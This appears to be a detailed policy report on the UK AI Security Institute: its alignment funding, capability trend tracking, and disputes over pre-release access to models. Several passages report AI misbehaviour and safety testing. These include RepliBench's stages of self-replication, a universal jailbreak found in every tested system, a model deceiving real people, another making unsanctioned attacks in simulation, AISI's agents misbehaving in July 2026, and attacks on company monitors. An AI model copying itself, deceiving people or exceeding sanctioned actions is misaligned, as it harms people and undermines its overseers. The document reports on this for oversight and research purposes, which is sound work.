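Funding outside researchers is the last step in the team's method. AISI already had a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, described in its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million, offers up to £1 million per project, along with computing resources and advice from AISI's researchers.

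The first grants came in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, British research agencies, philanthropic funders, and the Canadian and Australian institutes also contributed.

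UK AISI deliberately chose subjects that it thought safety researchers underrated. It sorted the questions in its call for proposals by discipline so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could go straight to the relevant part. The Alignment Project explained that it included computational complexity because the right mathematical definition can make a hopeless problem approachable, as entropy did for information theory.

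In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could steer AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make its results easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two other grants, one for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and one for research on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

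Most of these projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results. One early paper it supported is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026). Alignment midtraining adds material about good behaviour at an intermediate stage of a model's training, in the hope that the effects will last through later stages. The subject is experimental and much closer to AI companies' current practice than debate theory is.

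It is unclear whether there will be a second round. In February the government expected to open one, and the project's website gave summer 2026 as the date. The Alignment Project later wrote, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. AISI's list of posts includes no announcement of a new round. Several leading members of the alignment team left the institute in 2026, which may have made another round harder to run.

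#### What other governments fund

No other government's institute seems to have a comparable programme of alignment theory. Canada and Australia have supported the subject mainly by contributing to the British fund. Australia and Germany also signed cooperation agreements with Britain in 2026, but these do not set up research programmes. The international network's 2024 joint research fund was for work on synthetic content, which already causes harm.

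The White House called for similar funding a week before the British launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. But the American institute's own theoretical work is on measurement, such as the statistics of benchmarks, and its list of tasks does not mention loss of human control. Better statistics make test results more reliable, but they can't help a judge who does not understand the answer.

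### Whether theory can arrive in time

The history of debate is a good argument that theory is too slow. Seven years passed between the original proposal and a protocol that deals with obfuscated arguments, and correcting the main theorem took another year. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years but could take ten. If the first estimate is right, research at the old pace would finish too late.

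One reply is that progress was slow because few people worked on the problem. With 60 funded projects running in parallel, it should be faster, although work on some problems can't start until others are solved. A second reply is that AI can now do some of the work. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and other former AISI researchers founded in 2026, plans to automate much of its research. It argues that theory suits automation because a proof is either valid or not, which gives a model a clear target. As a sign of progress, it cites AI models' recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

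An automated check might well have found the faulty theorem in the prover-estimator paper within days. But no such check can establish that "stability" describes the arguments people have about research, and Resolution considers good definitions perhaps the hardest part of mathematics. It is not confident that automation will work in time. Irving also wants governments and companies to slow AI development now, which would give the theorists more time.

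An incomplete theory can still be useful. A developer that knows about obfuscated arguments can look for them in its own training, even without a solution. An experiment with people revealed this problem and theorists explained it afterwards, so theory and experiments seem to work best together. Funding may be the larger worry. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, questions whether safety funding can keep up with the industry's growth. Resolution alone hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

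### Whether the work belongs in the laboratories

Irving no longer thinks that most safety research belongs in AI companies, a view that *Reflections on AISI* calls "a bad take". He had held it because the companies have the most capable models, the computing power and the ability to put new methods into practice. Some research, such as full-scale training experiments, does need a company's resources. But Irving argues that this has led people in the companies to treat such research as the only kind that matters, and that they work on a narrow range of mostly experimental methods. If those methods stop working as models become more capable, few alternatives will be ready.

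Independent researchers are also freer to publish bad news, such as a proof that a popular training method must eventually fail, because they do not work for a company that depends on the method. Irving has an interest in this argument because he founded an independent organisation, but it is plausible anyway, since a company racing to release a model has little reason to publicise such a result.

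The argument supports independence from companies more than government research in particular. Irving left AISI for family reasons, and Resolution, a non-profit based in Berkeley, can pursue the same research without a government. A government mostly adds access to policymakers and other governments, and the ability to bring funders together.

The division between companies and outsiders is also less strict than the objection implies. Two Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project. It would make sense for outsiders to develop theory and test it on small models, and for companies to try the best ideas at full scale. However, nobody can make a company adopt a safer but slower method. Irving thinks the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that if so, even a little government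 pressure could decide whether companies adopt them.

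## Horizon scanning: tracking new capabilities, risks and opportunities

Whether alignment research can finish in time depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The institutes use horizon scanning to try to track that pace and the benefits that more capable AI could bring.

Horizon scanning tracks how capabilities change over time, whereas testing a single model measures what that model can do now. If a model fails a hacking task at the ninth step, the test ends with a failure, but someone scanning the horizon would also want to know that last year's best model got stuck at the second step.

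Horizon scanning also differs from forecasting. A forecaster commits to a date or a probability, such as a 50% chance that AI can do a month of programming work by 2029. Horizon scanners look for changes that have already begun, and for evidence that would reveal the next one. This caution makes sense because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular capabilities. Even if they could predict test scores, the real-world effects would remain highly uncertain, so the report considers planning for several scenarios essential.

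In the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI keeps progressing in both "Augmented Growth", where people keep a role in most tasks and the economy booms, and "Transformation Economy", where AI displaces many workers and most of the profits go overseas. A government that has planned for both still needs to find out early which one is happening.

UK AISI's published work uses four methods: comparing test results over several years, testing the skills a feared ability would require, interviewing experts, and monitoring how people use AI.

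### Two years of test results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out on 18 December 2025 and combined results from more than 30 models. Until then the institute had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. For each skill, staff plotted the best score that any model had reached by a given date. They did not name the models. These are some of the changes they found:

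| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher (2025) |
| Expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours (a model released six months later) |

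The biology result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the questions were so hard that the experts scored only 38%. A score 60% higher than that is about 61%.

The last row is good news, but it compares only two models. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI concludes that safeguards improve when a company works on them, not simply because its models become more capable.

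The Trends Report also includes one of AISI's few public results on uplift in biology. People without expertise wrote instructions for a virology experiment. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, or between 24% and 47% across the confidence interval. Writing a feasible procedure does not show that someone could carry it out.

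Trends over several years, unlike single tests, can be distorted by improvements in the testers' methods. When AISI spent two weeks refining the software around one model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. If staff make such improvements between two tests, some of the apparent progress comes from their work rather than from better models.

AISI planned to publish regular editions, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 does not include a second. Separate posts have updated some of the figures, most importantly the speed of progress in hacking.

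### Doubling times

AISI expresses that speed as a doubling time, the number of months in which the length of task a model can complete, in human working time, doubles. If models can now complete tasks of length L₀, then after *t* months they can complete tasks of length

L = L₀ × 2^(t/d), where *d* is the doubling time in months.

Suppose the limit today is one hour. After a year it would be:

- With a doubling time of four months: 1 × 2^(12/4) = 8 hours
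- With a doubling time of eight months: 1 × 2^(12/8) = 2.8 hours

After two years, the limits would be 64 hours and 8 hours. An error in the doubling time therefore matters more the further ahead a government plans.

To estimate *d*, staff find each model's 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then fit an exponential curve to the results of the models that were the best of their time.

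In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. By the time AISI published the new figure in May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, which seems right with only two data points.

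Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculated from METR's results that task length in software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated that hacking ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but Lyptus and AISI both used METR's method for their own estimates, so all three sets of estimates share its weaknesses.

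#### How the measure can mislead

AISI's later work on computing budgets showed that the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt distorts the result most. AISI kept the limit because without it the best models succeed so often that staff can't calculate a time horizon.

Even with the limit, Mythos Preview passed every attempt at the six longest tasks, so its estimated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the last data point. Staff had also timed few people on those tasks, so the human completion times that matter most to the estimate are the least certain.

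The starting date can also change the estimate, as the two Lyptus figures show. Individual models matter less, since AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model released before Mythos Preview.

A model also cannot necessarily take over a job as long as its time horizon. If a job consists of ten tasks, each at the model's 80% horizon, and every one has to succeed, the model will finish the job only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The UK government used time horizons for software in its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, but warned that the tasks behind them were precisely specified and self-contained, while real work is often more ambiguous.

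The token limit makes models look less capable than they are, while tidy tasks overstate their usefulness. Given these errors, it seems safe to conclude that task length has been doubling in months rather than years, but not to rely on the difference between a doubling time of four months and one of five.

### Component skills and RepliBench

When no model has an ability yet, every score is zero, so a trend line is of little use. AISI instead tests the skills that the ability requires. RepliBench, its set of tests for self-replication, covers four stages: getting the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running.

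The Trends Report gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. All the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

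An average over several stages can give a poor idea of how close the whole ability is. Suppose a model has these success rates at four stages, all of which it must complete:

- Stages: 90%, 90%, 20% and 10%
- Average: 52.5%
- Chance of completing all four, if they are independent: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.6%

If the next model succeeds 90% of the time at every stage, its average success rate is also 90%, but its chance of completing all four stages rises to 66%, about 40 times as high as the first model's. A government watching only the average would be too worried about the first model and surprised by the second. The success rate at the weakest stage is a better warning sign, so it helps that AISI also reports the stages separately.

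RepliBench measures models' ability to copy themselves, not their inclination to do so. AISI wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models deliberately doing badly and found none that reasoned openly about doing so.

### Asking experts what AI still lacks

Designing component tests requires knowing what the components are. In 2025 AISI interviewed experts about what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive labour. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues combined these interviews with a literature review and a workshop of AISI researchers in *Understanding AI Trajectories*. They concluded that, as of September 2025, AI systems lacked the general abilities needed for large-scale automation, and they identified eight indicators of progress.

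The summary, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, pairs the main limitations with evidence that would show progress:

| Limitation | Evidence to watch for |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check, such as strategic decisions | AI wins in contests that people judge, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people days or weeks | Longer time horizons, in software and other fields |
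| Messy, realistic surroundings | Success in field trials (Claude ran a vending machine in one and made no profit) |
| Unreliability | Fewer invented facts and fewer errors in long chains of reasoning |
| Difficulty learning on the job | Models that adapt their own weights in real applications |
| Few original insights | AI-written papers in leading journals |

Such a list is more useful than an expert's guess at a date, because anyone can check the signs later. Its main weakness is that AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect larger versions of today's language models to be enough, since it wanted to study the near future. People who think AI needs a fundamentally new approach might have named other barriers.

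A year later, some items on the list have held up better than others. Most of the experts considered AI models' lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. Since then, models have disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture and done original security research on AISI's Zero Energy network. They seem to have overcome this shortcoming first in work like this, where results are easy to check. Essays and strategic decisions are a harder test because it is less clear whether they succeed.

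The estimate for long tasks also looks too slow. AISI cited METR's doubling time of seven months, at which models would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2030. A month of work is about 160 hours, or 7.3 doublings from one hour. Starting from one-hour tasks in mid-2025, models would reach month-long tasks in autumn 2029 with a doubling time of seven months, or in early 2028 with the more recent figure of 4.2 months. The comparison is rough, because the newer figure is for tasks completed 80% of the time.

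### Monitoring the tools that agents use

The tools people give to AI agents are one clue to what people do with AI, which tests and interviews can't show. Tools limit what an agent can do, so an agent with only a search tool can look up a share price but can't sell the share. Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that makes one or more tools available to any compatible agent, and developers publish many of these servers on public websites.

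For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched two such sites, GitHub and Smithery, and found 19,388 working servers with 177,436 tools, dating from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent, such as by sending an email). Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein counted downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

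- Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads.
- Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months, mainly because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.
- The share of new servers with signs of help from AI coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.
- Servers that can make payments increased from 47 to 1,578 over the same 13 months.

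The number of payment tools grew 34-fold, about as fast as the total number of public tools, which grew 36-fold in the same period. The increase may still deserve attention because many of the new tools move cryptocurrency, and such transfers are hard to reverse.

The counting method may also explain part of the rise in action tools. A download does not show that anyone used a tool, and Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If one person installs a browser server with 20 action tools and another installs a search server with one perception tool, action tools make up 95% of the count. A trend towards larger servers could therefore look like a shift towards action tools. The data also exclude companies' private tools and many that run on remote servers.

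Tracking public tools can give early notice of wider use. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one in its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. But this method may not work for long. A tool that controls a browser can book a train or empty a bank account, so counting such tools reveals little about what they are used for. Agents that write their own tools as needed would leave no public trace.

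AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* says the work is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. Stein suggests using the counts to decide where regulators should ask for interviews or usage data, which seems better than treating them as a measure of risk.

Surveys can cover uses of AI that involve no tools. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, AISI found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. On a Reddit forum about AI companions, posts rose to more than 30 times their normal rate when a service went down, and many users described symptoms of withdrawal. The forum probably attracts the most attached users, so it can show that some people depend on AI companions but not how many.

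### Tracking the benefits

The abilities that worry governments are often also useful. AISI found that models could write a detailed laboratory procedure in seconds, while an expert takes several hours, and that their advice on failed experiments was better than that of experts. It planned to measure how much AI speeds up scientific research, which would give a government a reason to encourage some uses as well as restrict others.

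#### Defending computer networks

AISI's agenda includes research on how to give defenders an advantage, for example by giving them access to capable models before others. In spring 2026 the institute shared work with the NCSC on how defenders can use frontier AI, and in May it wrote that defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, which gives defenders what it calls an "adaptation buffer". A software company that needs three months to find and fix its flaws can finish within that time, but one that needs nine can't, so early notice is most valuable to organisations that can act quickly.

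There is much less evidence on defence. AISI has published doubling times for attack skills but no comparable series for defence, so the public can see that attackers' tools are improving but not whether defenders are keeping up. Regularly testing how quickly models find and repair flaws would help to fill this gap.

#### Productivity at work

AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes the pilot with the Future of Work Unit, a randomised trial in which 500 people did office tasks with or without a leading language model from early 2025. Staff chose four activities found in a wide range of jobs. Automatic graders marked the results, and people checked a sample. The table shows the statistically significant effects of having access to AI.

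| Activity | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes | +22% | – | – |
| Drafting technical specifications | +23% | – | – |
| Planning and prioritising work | – | – | – |
| Explaining information to others | – | −42% | +102% |
| All four | +25% | – | +61% |

The figures don't clearly support AISI's suggestion that AI helped least with planning because the task was open-ended. The overall quality gain of 25% is larger than either of the significant gains, so the other two tasks must have shown gains too, averaging about 28% if all four counted equally. These gains were too uncertain to count as significant. The automatic grader also agreed least with people on the planning task, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

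The 25% rise in quality and 61% rise in points per minute imply that people with AI took about 22% less time, but with 500 people spread over eight groups, that difference could be due to chance. AISI calls the results preliminary and can't yet say whether gains on single tasks make whole jobs more productive. The model was also about a year old when the results came out. AISI plans to test more activities and to have agents do them with little human help.

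#### Adoption in the United States

CAISI's public work on AI adoption still consists mostly of plans. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* describes agents as a great opportunity for economic competitiveness, provided that developers and users manage the security and reliability risks. It is about how agents use tools, a subject on which American and British work already overlaps, since Stein sorted the 177,436 tools using categories adapted from CAISI. These shared definitions are useful groundwork, but they don't show whether organizations such as hospitals or banks benefit from using agents.

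### How good the warnings have been

AISI's best early warning was about hacking. The Trends Report described rapid progress nine months before the NCSC saw a marked rise in attacks that used AI. In May 2026, AISI urged organisations to use a "critical window" to improve their security. That month it also warned that AI systems would probably become harder to oversee. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that this was happening, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

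AISI got the direction right but underestimated the speed. It described its eight-month doubling time as an upper bound, so the figure was not exactly wrong, but its next estimate was little more than half as long. The Trends Report also found that models still struggled with multi-stage attacks and rarely got past the first part of one simulated network. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. Zero Energy was also completed sooner than AISI had expected.

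The biggest development AISI failed to anticipate was the behaviour of its own agents in July 2026. The Trends Report's coverage of loss of control focused on self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests. The agents did neither, and AISI had published no trend covering what they did, although its study of cheating had given some warning. AISI seems to have been better at tracking capabilities it had already identified than at noticing new kinds of behaviour.

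Some warnings are still impossible to judge. RepliBench scores rose steeply, but no model is known to have copied itself across the internet of its own accord. The concern may have been exaggerated, or the warning may have come early enough to be useful.

#### Effects on decisions

In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the government presented the Trends Report as a clear public picture of what advanced AI can do. The government does not seem to have publicly attributed any particular decision to the report. The clearest case of a warning that influenced policy is the directors' letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026, but it is weak evidence for the value of publishing trends because it was a private warning from officials with access to him.

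Other links are plausible but less direct. AISI passes its findings on hacking to the NCSC, which advises businesses. In September 2026 the Prime Minister committed the government to working towards standards for the most capable systems, and AISI describes its part in this as a response to rapid progress in recent months. The trends have had a more direct effect on AISI, which built harder cyber ranges because the old ones were becoming too easy for models.

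*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, argues that the Trends Report documents abilities beyond the expertise of the people who evaluate them. This is a problem for open-ended questions in biology, where somebody has to judge the answer, but it matters less in hacking, where a program can check the result.

The study also points out that Britain has no effective system for reporting AI incidents. This is a serious gap for horizon scanning because test scores, expert opinions and downloads are indirect signs of what might go wrong. Incident reports from hospitals, banks and software projects would show actual failures, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for.

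## Access to models, secrecy and independence

AISI can add a new model to its trend lines only once it has access to the model. The most capable models are closed, and neither the British nor the American institute can force a developer to grant access. Both rely on agreements with developers, and in 2026 the British institute found that it also relied on the American government.

### How an unreleased model reaches the testers

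The joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 depended on two agreements. In April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share research, model access and expert staff, according to AISI. In August, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The two institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published their findings on 19 November. They published their report on o1, which covered hacking, biology and software development, on 18 December.

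OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December. The institutes therefore had the model before the public did, but people could use it for 13 days before they could read the results. This order helps a developer, which can fix a fault before users find it, more than it helps a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model at launch.

For present practice, the clearest public account of the terms comes from a private evaluator. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement, which covered only how well the model could do AI research. A government institute's terms may differ. The test went as follows:

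1. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence itself. It gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, and let METR interview a member of staff.
2. For ten business days METR could use the model through an API, a connection to the model on the company's own computers. It could also read the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task.
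3. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR then approved the final text.
4. The summary appeared on 1 September in the new model's system card.

METR called its assessment preliminary, which seems right. It had access for ten business days, which is enough time to run existing tests but not much else. AISI once spent two weeks, as long as METR's whole period of access, refining the software around a single model. A human uplift study would be even harder to fit in, so short access favours automated tests.

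Anthropic could legitimately use its right to edit the summary to correct mistakes and remove trade secrets, but readers can't see what it changed. METR's final approval gives readers some protection, because METR could have refused to put its name to a misleading text.

Some tests need deeper access than an API allows. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the government may have to host a model to run tests that examine its weights, and that hosting it creates a risk of theft. The memo proposes a highly secure government computing facility for these tests. Security seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, since the memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, at most about 3% of the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

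### Today's agreements and budgets

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since August 2024, including some of models that were still unreleased.

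The agreements cover research and tests before and after a model's release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for tests in classified settings, although CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified tests. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period of access, no right to publish and no duty to delay a release after a bad result. The public can't tell whether the agreements themselves include such terms.

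AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI did. It covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on societal resilience. AISI had signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI on safeguards. In July 2026, AISI reported early lessons from attacking AI companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch misbehaving models. An outsider could hardly do such work without the companies' help.

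AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The FAS memo puts CAISI's budget at $10 million in mid-2025. At the memo's exchange rate, £66 million is about $82 million, or roughly eight times as much. The American figure is old and does not come from an official budget document. It probably also understates CAISI's resources, because specialists from other agencies help with its tests. Still, a gap this large makes it less surprising that only the British institute has a big programme of alignment research.

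FAS proposes an enlarged American centre with 80–150 technical staff and $67–155 million a year, which would make it about the size of AISI or somewhat larger.

### The interruption of September 2026

For almost three years AISI's access depended mainly on whether companies were willing. In September 2026 the American government intervened.

- On 1 September Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.
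- On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI was not going to get these models before American officials had tested them, according to press reports cited by Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.
- On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day.
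- On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption for Anthropic's models lasted about 40 days, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

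An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The first reason is sensible if a model can find flaws in government networks. But the request also meant fewer independent testers during the weeks when a developer could still change the model. In July, the administration was already deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

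The interruption came at a bad time for AISI, whose tests are most developed in hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest overall hacking skills of any model the company had released. The interruption delayed AISI's work on the new models but did not prevent it, and by 23 October the institute had published results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in its simulated supply-chain attacks. Both models did well, but a poor result would have come after customers had started using them.

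Late testing is normal for Chinese models. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, three weeks after anyone could download it.

### The accord, the best-practice paper and European law

On 29 September, five days after Politico's report, President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

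In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the White House had given the companies until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

Outside auditors could be useful because they may see things that a model tester does not, such as whether staff followed the company's own rules. But the company chooses and pays them, and it can follow all its rules and still release a dangerous model, so an audit of this kind can't replace a test. The accord is voluntary, so it gives neither institute a right to access a model.

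The American president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement, which has no British equivalent, may matter more than the previous American measure.

AISI published its paper on technical best practice on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report. AISI presents it as part of the Prime Minister's commitment to work towards standards for secure development and "appropriate transparency". The paper draws on three years of testing and on work with partners such as CAISSI. The risks it describes during development weaken the case for relying on a test just before release. A company may use a new model in its own research for weeks or months before selling it, so the model may already have done damage inside the company by the time an outside tester gets access.

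The paper does not solve the problem of access, because AISI is not asking for power to impose anything. If the industry does agree on common practices, a developer that refuses to cooperate will at least be departing from a published norm. Earlier voluntary promises have had mixed results. Of the 20 companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit or joined them later, only 12 had published a safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

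The EU AI Office has legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access through an API or to the source code. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are meant for investigations and don't provide for routine testing of every model before release.

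### Does voluntary access make testers dependent?

In its research agenda, AISI describes itself as an "independent technical partner" to AI companies. Critics would say that it is hard to be both independent and a partner. A developer that dislikes a report can legally withhold its next model, so a tester has a reason to soften its findings or keep them private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute money to the Alignment Project, which AISI runs. That money supports outside researchers and not the staff who test models, but it still gives the institute an interest in the companies' goodwill.

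AISI's published work shows little sign of leniency towards developers. It described in detail how Mythos 5 deceived real people, and reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted more unsanctioned attacks in simulation than earlier OpenAI models did. The White House request explains Anthropic's decision to leave AISI out better than the first of these reports does, although the decision came four weeks after that report was published on 4 August. Stan quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that it was working with the American government to give more partners access. On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published their studies of the incident side by side, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls AISI's report independent. However, published reports can't show what a tester decided to leave out, so they don't rule out leniency.

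#### Findings that led to changes

The UK government says AISI's work strengthens safeguards in real systems and helps companies decide how to release models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. This count does not indicate how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed.

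The July incident contributed to Anthropic raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour in its models from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests. These disclosures included AISI's report and incidents of Anthropic's own. The change is modest, since Anthropic still released the new model.

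In the clearest example of a repair, findings from SecureBio, a private tester, led OpenAI to correct GPT-6.2 Astra's answers about evading biosecurity screening before it released the model. This shows that voluntary testing can work well when the fault is easy to fix and the developer wants to fix it. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a tester's findings meant cancelling a profitable launch.

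#### Would a law help?

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when government and company assessments of a model differ. Such a disagreement arose in September, when OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra more favourably than AISI did and nobody had the authority to settle the question. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safety framework, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to restrict or halt their use.

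Companies already give evaluators a lot of access voluntarily. METR could read a model's reasoning and interview staff, and CAISI gets models without their safeguards. Defenders of the present system can argue that a company that hands over a model only because the law requires it might do no more than it must and let its lawyers answer the questions. This is a good argument for keeping voluntary cooperation, but not against a legal minimum, since companies could still offer more.

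Jurisdiction is a more serious difficulty. The committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a company might then launch later in Britain. A law also might not have prevented the interruption in September, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a British legal duty and a conflicting request from the White House.

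FAS suggests that the American government examine whether it needs its own powers, such as a right to access models for safety tests. The United States is in a better position to use such powers because so many of the AI companies are American.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI rely less on early access. They suggest it could help build a British industry of private evaluators, and act as an honest broker on technical questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Some of this work doesn't require access to unreleased models. But private evaluators would still need access to the models they evaluate, and a small company has even less influence over a developer than a government does.

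### Secrecy and outside checks

AISI at first intended to publish little. In February 2024 it planned to give periodic updates but withhold detailed results and methods, because disclosing them might let people manipulate the tests (techUK, 2024). The institute has since become much more open, especially about hacking. It now names the models it tests and often publishes the number of attempts, the cost of each and the known faults in the test. It has also released its testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one.

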